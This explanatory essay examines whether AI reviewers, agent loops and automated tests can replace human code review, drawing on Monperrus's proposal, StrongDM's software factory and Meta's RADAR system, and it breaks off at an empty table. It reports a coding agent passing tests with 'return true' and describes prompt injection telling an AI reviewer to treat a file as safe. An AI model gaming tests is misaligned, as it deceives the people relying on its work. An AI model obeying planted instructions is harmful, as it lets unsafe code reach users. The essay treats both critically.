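# Replacing human code review with AI reviewers, agent loops and automated tests

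## How code is checked before it ships, and what coding agents changed

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the product. The practice is routine in commercial software and large open-source projects. At Google, colleagues review essentially every change, according to the company's book on its engineering practice. Teams also use automated checks, which build and test the program without anyone reading the code. Both practices developed when people wrote code about as fast as others could read it. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on their own, can write code faster than people can read it, and software teams now disagree about whether a person still needs to read what the agents write.

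### One change, from edit to live service

Suppose customers complain that an online shop's checkout page rejects discount codes pasted with a space at the end. A developer finds the function that looks up the codes and adds a line that removes the space. She also writes a test, a short program that calls the function with a code that ends in a space and fails unless the function returns the right discount. She runs it on her own machine along with the older checkout tests.

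Then she proposes her edits as a single *change*, which GitHub users call a pull request and Meta's engineers call a diff. This triggers *continuous integration* (CI), in which a server builds the whole program with the new line in it and runs the tests, including those other people wrote for other parts of the shop. Most teams use CI as a *gate*, a check that a change must pass before it can go further. If the gift-card page uses the same function and the new line breaks that page, CI will stop the change, provided someone has written a test for gift cards.

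Next, a colleague reads the change. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes this process at Google. The author checks the results of the automatic analysers and sends the change to a reviewer, who sees the old and new code side by side and comments on particular lines. The author edits the code or replies. Once everything is settled, the reviewer marks the change "LGTM" (looks good to me). In the shop example, the reviewer might raise issues other than bugs, such as pointing out that a function for cleaning up typed text already exists, or asking why the fix is in the lookup and not in the form where customers type.

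After approval, the developer *merges* the change into the shared codebase (at Meta, it "lands"). Customers do not have it yet. In a *staged release*, the shop gives the new version to perhaps one customer in a hundred, watches error counts and completed orders, and widens the group if nothing looks wrong. If orders drop, the engineers *roll back*, putting the previous version back into service. Taking the change out of the codebase is a *revert*, and the *revert rate* is the share of merged changes that teams later undo. A failure that affects the live service is a *production incident*.

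Of all these checks only the colleague's reading needs a second person, and it is often the slowest part of the whole route.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Code review began as a much more laborious process. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan described the procedure he had introduced at IBM. Four people took part: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. They studied the material beforehand and then met. One of them, usually the coder, explained the logic aloud, covering every branch at least once, while the others listened for errors. They classified each error, but Fagan forbade them to look for solutions in the meeting because he thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. Sessions lasted no more than two hours, because after that people stopped noticing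 errors. The coder then made the repairs and the moderator verified them. If the repairs touched more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again. For systems software, the whole procedure took the four people a combined 90 to 100 hours.

Fagan justified the expense by estimating that late repairs cost 10 to 100 times as much as early ones. His most quoted result comes from a 4,439-line business program at the insurer Aetna. Inspections caught 38 of the 46 known errors per thousand lines, or 82%, and testing found the rest. The result covers one program by two programmers, and the percentage counts only errors that somebody eventually noticed. Still, it shows what people can find when finding errors is their only task and they have days to do it.

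Few teams kept using Fagan's procedure. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces how they moved away from it. In the early 1990s Lawrence Votta found that inspectors spotted most defects while preparing alone, which made the meeting look like a poor use of four people's time. Open-source projects such as Linux and Apache, whose contributors could not meet, reviewed code by email. Google built a web tool for review in 2006, and GitHub's launch in 2008 made the pull request the common form. CI spread over the same period, and teams began to require a passing build before they asked a colleague to look. Fagan's procedure had been reduced to one or two people reading a small change at their own desks when they had time.

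### What reviewers deliver

Researchers at Microsoft and Google then studied what this lighter practice achieved, and the results surprised the people doing it. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. In both survey groups, 44% named finding defects as their top reason for review, but only 14% of the comments dealt with defects. Most of those pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and just five concerned security. The largest group of comments, at 29%, suggested making code clearer, following better practices or removing unused code, none of which affected correctness.

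Their explanation was that reviewers often do not understand the change well enough to find deep problems. Questions about what the code was for made up the second-largest group of comments. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review. Reviewers who knew the files left more detailed comments and were more likely to point out subtle faults.

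*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported similar findings from a larger body of Microsoft data. About 15% of comments indicated a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability, or how easily the code can be changed later. Programmers judged 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third time. Useful feedback became less common when a review covered 20 or more files.

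The title claims more than the numbers support. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that the share of comments that mention defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch, which is called *recall*. A reviewer who leaves twenty comments, three of them about bugs, may have caught every bug in the change or only one in ten. (*Precision* is the share of a reviewer's reported defects that are real.) Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only threads with at least two comments, so their count would have missed a reviewer's "this condition is backwards" if the programmer fixed the code without replying. Neither Microsoft paper measured recall. The safer reading is that reviewers write mostly about things other than defects, and that the defects they do mention are mostly shallow.

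The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary. The logs they studied, which cover about nine million changes, show that review had become a light process. The median change was 24 lines, usually with one reviewer, and the median time from request to approval was under four hours, compared with about 24 hours at Microsoft. They also surveyed 44 engineers about a recent change. Two said the comments had found a bug, and all 44 agreed that review at Google was valuable.

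Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees valued benefits that are harder to count, such as learning how other parts of the system worked and knowing what their colleagues were about to change. Managers liked that nobody could make a change secretly. Sadowski and colleagues found some sign of this learning in the logs, where engineers had seen clearly more files than they had edited because they had reviewed the rest. But seeing a file is a weak proxy for knowing it, and Bacchelli and Bird conceded that they had only people's word for these benefits. Anything that replaces the human reader therefore has to do four jobs: catch defects, keep the code maintainable, spread knowledge of it, and keep the team aware of what is changing, though the evidence that people do the last two well is mostly testimony.

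### What coding agents changed

A *coding agent* is a language model with tools. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, defines it by the *agent loop*, in which the model reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, takes in the results, and repeats these steps until it reaches the goal or a stopping rule ends the run. Given the complaint about discount codes, an agent would search the codebase for the lookup function, add the line, run the tests, read the failure message from the gift-card page, revise the line and run the tests again, without a developer needing to type anything in between.

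One effect of coding agents is that there is more code to review. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the average change landed by a person at Meta roughly doubled in size in a year. It also reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in data from Houck's own company, DX, which sells analytics about developers' work. Human reviewers were already weakest on larger changes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, engineering directors began saying in January 2026 that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it.

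Before coding agents, developers at Google spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing code, or about 8% of a forty-hour week, according to Sadowski and colleagues. Monperrus cites the same study for a higher figure, 10 to 15% of working hours. Czerwonka and colleagues give six hours a week for developers generally, a figure they took from a survey. Developers do not gain more time for review when an agent doubles the amount of code to read.

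Coding agents can also make it harder for reviewers to understand a change, which was already the hard part of review. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers talked to the author in person in 20 to 40% of cases. When an agent wrote the code, the colleague who asked for it may not know why a given line is there.

Teams have three substitutes for human reviewers, and they differ in the problems they can detect. An *AI reviewer* is a separate model, or group of models, that inspects the finished change and comments on it, blocks it or approves it. In *self-correction*, the agent that wrote the code also checks and repairs it inside the agent loop. With *tests as the gate*, a change merges if it passes CI, and no person or model reviews it.

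Suppose the agent in the shop misread the complaint and stripped every space, including those in the middle of a code, so that two different discounts became one. It would probably write a test that matched its misreading, and the test would pass. The agent would have no failure to correct, and a gate made only of its own tests would let the change through. An older test with a two-word discount code would stop it, if one existed. An AI reviewer given the original complaint might notice the mismatch, but its verdict is a judgement, so it can approve bad changes or reject good ones. Teams can combine self-correction, test gates and AI review, and many also keep a human reviewer.

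### How far the shift has gone

The most recent figures come from a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, reported in November by Kerner (2026) in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI review tool and stands to gain from reports that human review is overloaded. LeadDev questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the survey. Among the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

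Most of the organisations in the 47% still have people review code in addition to the agent. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. The survey's wording leaves unclear whether a separate AI reviewer checked the code or the agent checked its own work, which are different safeguards. Earlier in 2026, LeadDev found that 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% in 2025, but it asked a different question, so the 28% and 47% figures can't be used to measure growth.

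The remaining human review looks superficial in places. Of the respondents, 58% said that they understand the intent of AI-written changes but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check whether the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge what else a change might affect. These are opinions, and there is no baseline for human-written code, where Bacchelli and Bird had found a decade earlier that understanding was the main difficulty. Perhaps more telling, few respondents could check whether review works, because only 22% said that their organisations track the defects that escape into production.

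Harjot Gill, chief executive of the AI code review vendor CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. He said engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the privilege of skipping it until their record improves. LeadDev also asked its respondents who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it, and a system merges it; 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

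Proposals for changing code review fall into three groups. Monperrus would end mandatory human review and let agents approve the vast majority of changes, with human approval only for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. In the system Houck describes, Meta's engineers exempt only selected lower-risk changes from human review. Kamalı and colleagues would have agents do much of the inspection but people make the decisions in each review, so that judgement and accountability stay with someone who understands the change.

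## The case for ending human code review

Monperrus, a software-engineering researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published his paper in June 2026. He believes it is the first to call for coding agents to replace mandatory human review completely. He argues that agents can now serve every purpose of review at lower cost, and that people cannot meaningfully check the code agents write, so requiring them to try is not worthwhile. StrongDM, which sells security software, had already gone further in July 2025, when it set up a team whose members neither write nor read code.

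### Monperrus's argument

Monperrus's first argument is about defects. A human reviewer usually reads only the lines that a change adds or removes. An agent doesn't get tired, and it can also read the rest of the file, the tests and the history of every function involved, and trace how data moves through the program. If it finds a fault, it can write a fix and run the tests.

He argues that AI can also serve the other purposes of review. Formatting tools already enforce much of a team's style, and he expects agents to handle the rest, such as consistent naming. He acknowledges research in which GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote vulnerable code fairly often, but says a model can search for known classes of vulnerability more systematically than a developer who checks occasionally. Agents can also explain each change and update the documentation when the change merges, which he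 considers more reliable for spreading knowledge than a busy colleague's comments.

Monperrus also lists team awareness among the purposes of review, but he leaves it out of his goal-by-goal case. An explanation that an agent writes at merge time informs the team only if people read it, and part of the appeal of his proposal is that people would have less to read.

Many teams now have coding agents write the code and people review it. Monperrus calls this a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right and contain a subtle error. The reviewer sees plausible code and passing tests, finds a thorough check too tiring, and approves. As the agents write more, the review queue grows and each change gets less attention, so the team loses both the speed of the agents and the protection of review.

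There is little evidence that human reviewers rubber-stamp code written by AI agents. Monperrus cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues for this claim, but it predates such agents. Engineers who told LeadDev that they only partly understood AI-written changes give the claim better support.

His last step concerns cost, and careful reading certainly takes a lot of time. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites one audit that took 66 person-hours for 58 submissions and another that took about 108 for 333 samples. The averages are roughly 68 minutes per submission and 19 minutes per sample, although a research audit is probably more thorough than an ordinary review.

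Monperrus argues in words, but a formula makes the trade-off clearer. Let *c* be the cost of one human review, *p* the chance that a change still contains a serious defect after the agents have checked it, *h* the chance that a human reviewer would catch that defect, and *L* the loss if it reached customers. Counting defects alone, human review pays for itself when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a review costs $50, 2% of changes still contain a serious defect, and a reviewer catches 15% of those. Review then prevents a serious defect in 0.3% of changes, so it pays only if such a defect would cost more than about $16,700. A broken link on a help page won't cost that much, but charging every customer twice might.

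Monperrus claims that *p* falls as agents improve while *c* stays the same, and that reviewing routine changes already costs more than it saves. He may be right, but he estimates none of these quantities, and the numbers above are invented. If *p* were 10% instead of 2%, the same review would pay for itself once the potential loss reached about $3,300.

### Where he would keep people

Despite its title, *The End of Code Review* proposes that people still approve high-risk, architecturally novel and regulated changes. Monperrus would leave the routine work to agents: ordinary features, bug fixes, refactors and updates to external libraries.

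Monperrus also grants that an AI reviewer may approve a questionable change without comment, whereas a person who is unsure will usually say so. He would have several different models agree before a change merges, and train them to abstain when they are uncertain. AI reviewers are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the material it reads. For example, a contributor to the shop's code could add a note telling any AI reviewer to treat the file as safe. He accepts that no defence fully solves this, and that human reviewers don't have the same weakness.

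He concedes less to other objections. Some critics say agents cannot judge whether a change fits the long-term design of a system, or whether new data collection violates users' reasonable expectations of privacy. He replies that review was never the right place for those decisions and assigns them to design documents, requirements work and monitoring after release. He suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace the informal conversations that review provides. Both take engineers' time, which he leaves out of his cost comparison.

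In his conclusion, Monperrus keeps people for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that nobody has given the agents. This exception could cover a great many changes. In the discount-code example, perhaps only the marketing manager knows whether "SPRING 10" and "SPRING10" are different offers. The change looks like a routine bug fix, so nothing prompts the agent that writes it or the agent that reviews it to seek clarification.

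In *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, Crosley argues that human judgement is central to the work, whereas Monperrus treats it as an occasional exception. Crosley is a developer who runs a pipeline much like the one Monperrus recommends, in which separate agents check correctness, conventions and security, and a different model then tries to find fault with the result. He agrees that agents now inspect code better than a tired person does. But agents check code against a specification, and on any change that matters someone has to decide what the specification should be. Crosley's evidence is his own experience, and his worked example concerns agents that checked his blog posts. Still, neither he nor Monperrus would make a person read every change before it merges.

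### Fixing bugs and noticing them

Monperrus says he presents no new experiment, so his case depends on other people's results. His main evidence that agents are capable enough comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the code, and its fix must pass tests it cannot see. By his account, scores rose from about 1.7% for an early GPT-4 system to over 70% for the best agents in late 2025, and are now above 80%.

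These scores somewhat exaggerate the progress, because some of the later ones come from a hand-checked subset of the tasks and because, according to *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), leaked solutions and weak tests inflated many results. The larger problem for his argument is that every SWE-bench task begins with a description of a fault, whereas a reviewer has to notice what is wrong with a change that its author believes is finished.

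Models score much lower on tests of whether they can notice problems themselves. In *GBQA* (2026), models look for bugs in games without being told what is wrong, and leading models do substantially worse on it than on the hand-checked SWE-bench tasks. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) had eight models review 350 changes from open-source projects, and they found between 15% and 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. All eight scored lower when shown more of the surrounding code, which is a problem for Monperrus's view that an agent's ability to take in more context is a major advantage.

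But Kumar's test is a poor measure of the agents Monperrus has in mind. Each model got a fixed prompt of at most 2,500 tokens, roughly a few pages of text, whereas a coding agent could have opened files and run the tests. The scoring also treats the human comments as the correct answers, so human reviewers automatically get a perfect score and a model gets no credit for finding a real bug that the reviewers missed.

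*PROBE* (October 2026) comes closer. Ten models, working as coding agents, searched whole codebases for bugs, and their findings were compared with the bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. The best result recovered 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs. A panel of AI judges considered most of the agents' findings real bugs, but they were of a different kind. Agents tended to find local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic or a faulty comparison, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of input and errors in the functions that other programs call. The shop's failure to handle a pasted space would be the maintainers' kind of bug. Stronger models mostly reported more bugs without reporting better ones, which counts against Monperrus's expectation that improving agents will steadily leave less for people to catch.

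These results don't show that human reviewers would do better. The bugs in *PROBE* were already in the codebase when maintainers fixed them, so anyone who reviewed the code before it was merged had missed them too. The results do suggest that agents and people notice different things, which is a good reason to add AI reviewers but a weak reason to remove human ones.

Monperrus cites studies of AI review, but the main ones date from 2022 and 2023. One describes CodeReviewer, a model trained to write comments on code changes. He reports that its comments were at least comparable to those of trained reviewers on a significant fraction of the test set. Models have improved a lot since then, so these studies probably understate what current agents can do, but they can't establish that current agents have crossed the threshold he claims.

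### StrongDM's software factory

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) is StrongDM's own account of its experiment in developing software without human code review. StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's internal systems. McCarthy, its co-founder and chief technology officer, formed the team behind the experiment with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan on 14 July 2025. Earlier models had accumulated errors on long tasks until the program collapsed. With a new version of Claude 3.5 in October 2024, McCarthy saw correct work begin to accumulate instead. The team therefore prohibited people from writing or reviewing code. People would write specifications and descriptions of how customers use the product, and agents would do everything else. McCarthy calls this arrangement a *software factory*.

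The team did not get far until it added tests, and then the agent learned to pass them without doing the work. McCarthy's example is `return true`, a line of code that makes a function return "true" for every input. He doesn't say which function it appeared in, but the danger is clear in StrongDM's line of business. If a function decides whether a user may open a file, and its only test checks a user who should have access, `return true` passes the test and lets everyone open every file.

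More tests of the same kind would not have solved this, because the agent could edit any test in the codebase to accept its code. The team instead used *held-out scenarios*, which describe what a customer needs to do and are often stored outside the codebase, where the coding agent cannot see them. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back some of their data so that a model cannot score well by memorising the answers.

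The team also stopped using a simple pass or fail, because much of its software contained language models, which can behave differently each time they run. So agents run each scenario many times, and another model often judges whether the outcome would have satisfied the user. McCarthy defines *satisfaction* as the fraction of observed runs, across all scenarios, that probably would have satisfied the user.

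Here is how that might look for an invented set of 200 runs:

| Scenario | Runs | Judged satisfactory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new employee gets access to the shared drive | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| A manager approves a request in Slack | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| A contractor's access ends on the agreed date | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| A dismissed employee loses all access at once | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| **All scenarios** | **200** | **180** | **90%** |

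Satisfaction is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%, even though a dismissed employee kept some access in more than a quarter of the runs of the last scenario. The total also depends on which scenarios the team runs and how often. If the agents ran the first scenario 250 times and it succeeded at the same rate, satisfaction would rise to 376 ÷ 400, or 94%, with no improvement in the software. A lenient judge would distort the total further. If the judging model accepted every good run and half of the bad ones, a measured 90% would mean that only 80% of runs had satisfied the user. A team that used this number as a gate would need a separate minimum for each dangerous scenario and some human checks on the judge, neither of which McCarthy's essay describes.

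StrongDM's software works with products such as Slack and Okta, which manages employee logins, but those companies limit how many requests a customer can send. To let the team run scenarios in bulk, the agents built working imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets, which the team calls the Digital Twin Universe. According to McCarthy, StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations and test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services.

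Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, explains that the team made each copy by giving a coding agent the public documentation for a service's programming interface and having it write a program that responded in the same way. Taylor added that he tested each copy with the popular public software libraries for connecting to that service, aiming for complete compatibility. This should catch many mistakes, but it would probably miss those in behaviour that the documentation omits and the libraries never trigger. Code that relied on such a mistake would pass every scenario but fail when a customer used it.

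### Judging the factory from outside

Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, gives the best outside account. He visited in October 2025, when the team was three months old, and saw working demonstrations of the coding agent, the copied services and a crowd of simulated users. The copies impressed him most. He compared the held-out scenarios to hiring an outside team to attack the product, which is expensive and very effective. He also found it striking that anyone would build security software from unreviewed code. Monperrus would probably object too, since changes to access controls are an obvious candidate for the high-risk class that he leaves to people.

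Willison's main doubt was about money. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room to improve. Willison calculated that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer and said the methods interested him far less at that price. An engineer who costs $150 an hour and reviews code for 3.2 hours a week, the average at Google before coding agents, costs a little under $100 a day in review time. The two figures aren't equivalent, because the $1,000 also pays for writing the code and McCarthy offers it as a target. Even so, StrongDM's example doesn't support the claim that agents check code more cheaply than people.

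A bigger gap is that McCarthy reports no satisfaction scores, defect or revert rates, or counts of production incidents, and doesn't compare the factory with a team that reviews its code. Willison's account doesn't supply these figures either. It is also unclear how much of the software StrongDM's customers used came from the factory. StrongDM's *Products* page offers three components from it: CXDB, which stores agents' conversation histories; an identity service; and Attractor, the coding agent itself. Outsiders can inspect CXDB, which Willison found had about 32,000 lines of code. When he looked, the public version of Attractor had no code, only three documents with specifications that readers could give their own agents to build it.

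The factory shows that three engineers could get agents to build substantial working software without reading the code themselves. Only StrongDM could say whether that software was safe or reliable. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) warns that models that judge code may share the blind spots of the models that wrote it, and that when the software fails, nobody may understand it well enough to find out why.

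Dexter Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran into something like this. He operated a fully automated factory for about four months without anyone reading the code, according to *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026). He judged it a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to trace. Osmani blames the gap between the amount of code and what anyone understands of it, which can grow while every test passes. In the Heavybit podcast interview *Ep. #12, The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy said he used to tell people to read the plans and skip the code, but now doubts that models can write good code unattended. He is describing one project, and he has a commercial interest in that conclusion because HumanLayer sells tools for people who work alongside agents.

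His experience does point to something satisfaction doesn't measure. Scenarios test what a program does, so two programs can both score 90% even if one has become far harder to change. Human reviewers put much of their effort into keeping code easy to change. McCarthy might reply that this matters less when agents do all the maintenance. Tracking whether later changes to the factory's software took longer or broke more would test that, but he has given no such figures.

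The project's later history doesn't settle the matter. On 15 January 2026, three weeks before McCarthy's essay appeared, Delinea, a company that manages access to sensitive systems, agreed to buy StrongDM (Delinea, 2026). It completed the purchase on 5 March and promoted StrongDM's access controls in its announcement. Delinea and the security-key maker Yubico have since marketed a product for AI software factories that requires a person to authorise deployment, though nothing connects that product to StrongDM's own factory. McCarthy has left to run a company called Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to his speaker profile on the conference site Sched. On its website, Diffusion, apparently the same company, promises large organisations "clear ownership" and "risk controls" but doesn't say whether anyone reads the code. It is unclear whether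 Delinea still runs the original factory.

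## The case for exempting low-risk changes: Meta's automatic approval system

Meta (2022) stated that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". By May 2026, however, the company had merged more than 331,000 changes on the approval of an automatic system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). Meta's engineers argue that reviewers' time is scarce and some changes are far more dangerous than others, so people should read the changes where reading is most likely to prevent harm. They don't go as far as Monperrus, who claims that agents can take over nearly all review.

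Meta reports that the average change merged by a person grew by 105.9% in a year, counting significant lines, while the number of changes per developer per month grew by 51%. If both figures describe the same body of work, each developer now produces about three times as much code as a year earlier. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth to coding agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and Houck adds that reviewers in some large groups face thousands of pending changes. He also reports that developers ideally want to spend about 7% of their time on review, so few would volunteer to clear the backlog.

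Houck approves of RADAR, which merges code by itself for part of the codebase, because it saves human attention for the changes that need judgement. But in his own research, developers said they wanted AI to flag risky changes and handle routine checks, and explicitly did not want it to merge code by itself.

### Predicting which changes will cause incidents

The case for exempting low-risk changes depends on telling dangerous changes from harmless ones before they merge. Meta does this with its Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. According to Meta (2025), the score comes from a version of Llama, Meta's language model, fine-tuned for this task.

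In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) explain how they built the model that scores each change's risk. They collected 855,282 changes from one part of Meta, 1,981 of which had caused incidents. Meta's experts investigate every incident and identify its trigger, so these labels are more reliable than those in most research of this kind, which infers from later bug fixes which change caused the problem. They trained the model on each change's title, test plan and edited lines, followed by a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it had not. A new change's score is the probability the model gives that a 1 comes next.

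Meta ranks changes by score and expresses its thresholds as percentiles. A threshold of P20 admits the 20% of changes with the lowest scores, and P50 admits the safer half.

The researchers tested the model on 181,052 later changes, of which 305, or 0.17%, had caused incidents. The riskiest 5% by score contained 26.2% of the incidents, and the riskier half contained 88.5%. There was one incident per 113 changes in the riskiest 5%, and about one per 2,600 in the safer half. If human reviewers had already stopped 15% (an invented figure) of the potential incidents in each group, they would have read about 640 changes in the riskiest 5% for each incident they prevented, and about 14,600 in the safer half. A company short of reviewers would do better to assign them to the riskiest changes.

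Meta first used such scores during code freezes, such as the one over the holiday shopping season, when it used to stop most changes from merging. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) reports that an earlier statistical model held back only 16% of changes in the winter 2023 freeze. Developers merged 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze, and outages fell by 52%, though other improvements between the two winters may have contributed. More importantly, developers at Meta still normally reviewed each other's code, so the result supports using a score to sort changes but doesn't show that the safer ones can skip review.

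### How a change gets through RADAR

RADAR combines the risk score with several other checks. Most changes must pass all of them, and a change that fails any check goes to a human reviewer. The conditions depend on who or what wrote the change.

Some changes come from a *codemod*, a program that makes the same kind of edit across a codebase, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears. If a codemod follows fixed rules, Meta approves the program once and then accepts its output without scoring each change or having a model read it. Other codemods use AI to write the edits, so their output needs individual checks. Meta's internal tool RACER also generates changes, using written instructions called *runbooks*. Many of these changes are maintenance, such as deleting unused code.

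| Source | Risk threshold | AI reviewer reads each change | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule codemod | None | No | Prior approval of the codemod |
| AI codemod | P20 | Yes | Prior review of its configuration |
| Runbook with an established safety record | P50 | Yes | 60-day risk history, daily cap |
| Other runbook | P20 | Yes | 60-day risk history, daily cap |
| Human author | P5 by default | Yes | Eligible role, on-call rotation |

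For runbooks only, RADAR checks the results of the previous 60 days of changes, so a runbook that has started to cause trouble can lose its exemption. Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which limits how many bad changes faulty instructions can produce before someone notices.

The default threshold is stricter for human authors than for runbooks. This makes some sense, because a runbook repeats one kind of task and builds up a record on it, while a developer's changes may range from fixing a typo to rewriting the payment system. Human authors must also be linked to an on-call rotation, the group of engineers who respond when a service fails, and must either hold an eligible job or have made more than ten changes in the past year. Software engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days.

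Fixed rules then exclude whole categories of change. RADAR won't approve changes to open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting controls, or anything that already requires an extra reviewer. When the author is human, it also rejects drafts, changes that a reviewer has turned down, changes during a code freeze, and changes without acceptable CI results. Lists of forbidden phrases and file names exclude further changes.

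The risk score comes next. The table's thresholds for automated sources apply in one organisation within Meta and its partners, and other organisations can set their own. That organisation has loosened the threshold for some automated changes so much that the score barely filters them, which leaves the decision mostly to the AI reviewer.

That reviewer looks for signs of safety and risk in the edited code. Removing dead code, adding log messages, updating tests and improving error handling count as safe. A change to business logic that needs human judgement counts as a risk, and a single risk signal sends the change to a person. If the change affects what the program does, the model must also judge it correct and low-risk. The model approves a change only if it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher across all the edits.

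Abreu and colleagues decided against prompting a model to write down a risk score, partly because such numbers may not mean the same thing from one change to the next. RADAR's confidence rating measures something else, but it could have the same problem. Meta chose 8 as the cut-off, and a rating of 8 doesn't mean that the model is right 80% of the time.

Before any change merges, RADAR runs deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input. An automated change then waits for a set period, during which reviewers can still reject it. If a human author's change passes the checks above, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review. The author can still choose to wait for a colleague's review.

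In the online shop, a change that only adds a log message to the discount-code lookup might qualify for automatic approval. The change that strips spaces from the codes should not, because it alters how customers pay, probably in a file with a history of incidents, and involves a business decision about which codes count as different offers. RADAR has a rule for such decisions, but the rule works only if the AI reviewer recognises that the change involves one.

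### What Meta reports

By the time Meta published its results, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. On its busiest day it reviewed about 25,000. Meta reports that the changes RADAR reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the production incident rate. Statistical tests show that differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

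The revert and incident rates cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% that it did not merge. If none of those changes ever merged, they could not have been reverted or caused incidents, so including them makes both rates look better than they were. Per merged change, the revert rate would then be about half that of other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. If people reviewed and merged the 38% instead, the published rates mix automatic and human approval. The gap in incidents is large in either case, but the gap in reverts is less impressive than it first appears.

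Meta also had experts examine the incidents by hand, and they apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is more relevant to the case for exemption than the ratios, because it addresses what would have happened with a reviewer. However, the experts were Meta's own, and they were judging a small number of cases after the fact. If other changes caused incidents at the 0.17% rate that Abreu and colleagues measured, one fiftieth of that rate would mean only about 18 incidents among the 535,290 changes.

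During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50. RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes over a week. Meta describes this as an increase but gives no earlier figure, so the size of the effect is unknown. Meta also says that safety remained stable, citing the same one-third and one-fiftieth rates for the whole set of changes. Those rates combine changes from before and after the switch, so they might barely have changed even if incidents had doubled among the newly exempt changes.

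The speed results are harder to interpret. Meta says that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", but no duration can fall by more than 100%. Houck reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. That is plausible, but Meta doesn't give the before and after times needed to confirm it. The most recent review times it has published in hours are from early 2021, when the median change waited a few hours for review and the slowest quarter took up to about a day. Meta also reports that the median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower with RADAR.

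Meta calls its method for these speed estimates "difference in differences", which means comparing how two groups changed over time instead of how they differed at a single moment. The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without RADAR, and Meta has not published the full calculation. Simple changes probably got quick reviews before RADAR existed, so some of the difference may come from the kind of change RADAR handles.

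### How much of the safety gap comes from sorting

The same problem is much more serious for the safety figures, because RADAR is designed to select changes that are unlikely to cause incidents. The changes it selects should have a lower incident rate than other changes even if its approval process prevents no incidents.

Meta illustrates its risk score with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 out of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, an average rate of 1%, then the 1,000 flagged changes would include 60 of them, a rate of 6%. The other 9,000 would include 40, a rate of about 0.44%. Before review, a flagged change is therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

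The same arithmetic works on the results that Abreu and colleagues measured, which are less favourable than the illustration:

| Share flagged as riskiest | Share of incidents caught | Flagged group's rate, relative to average | Other changes' rate, relative to average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
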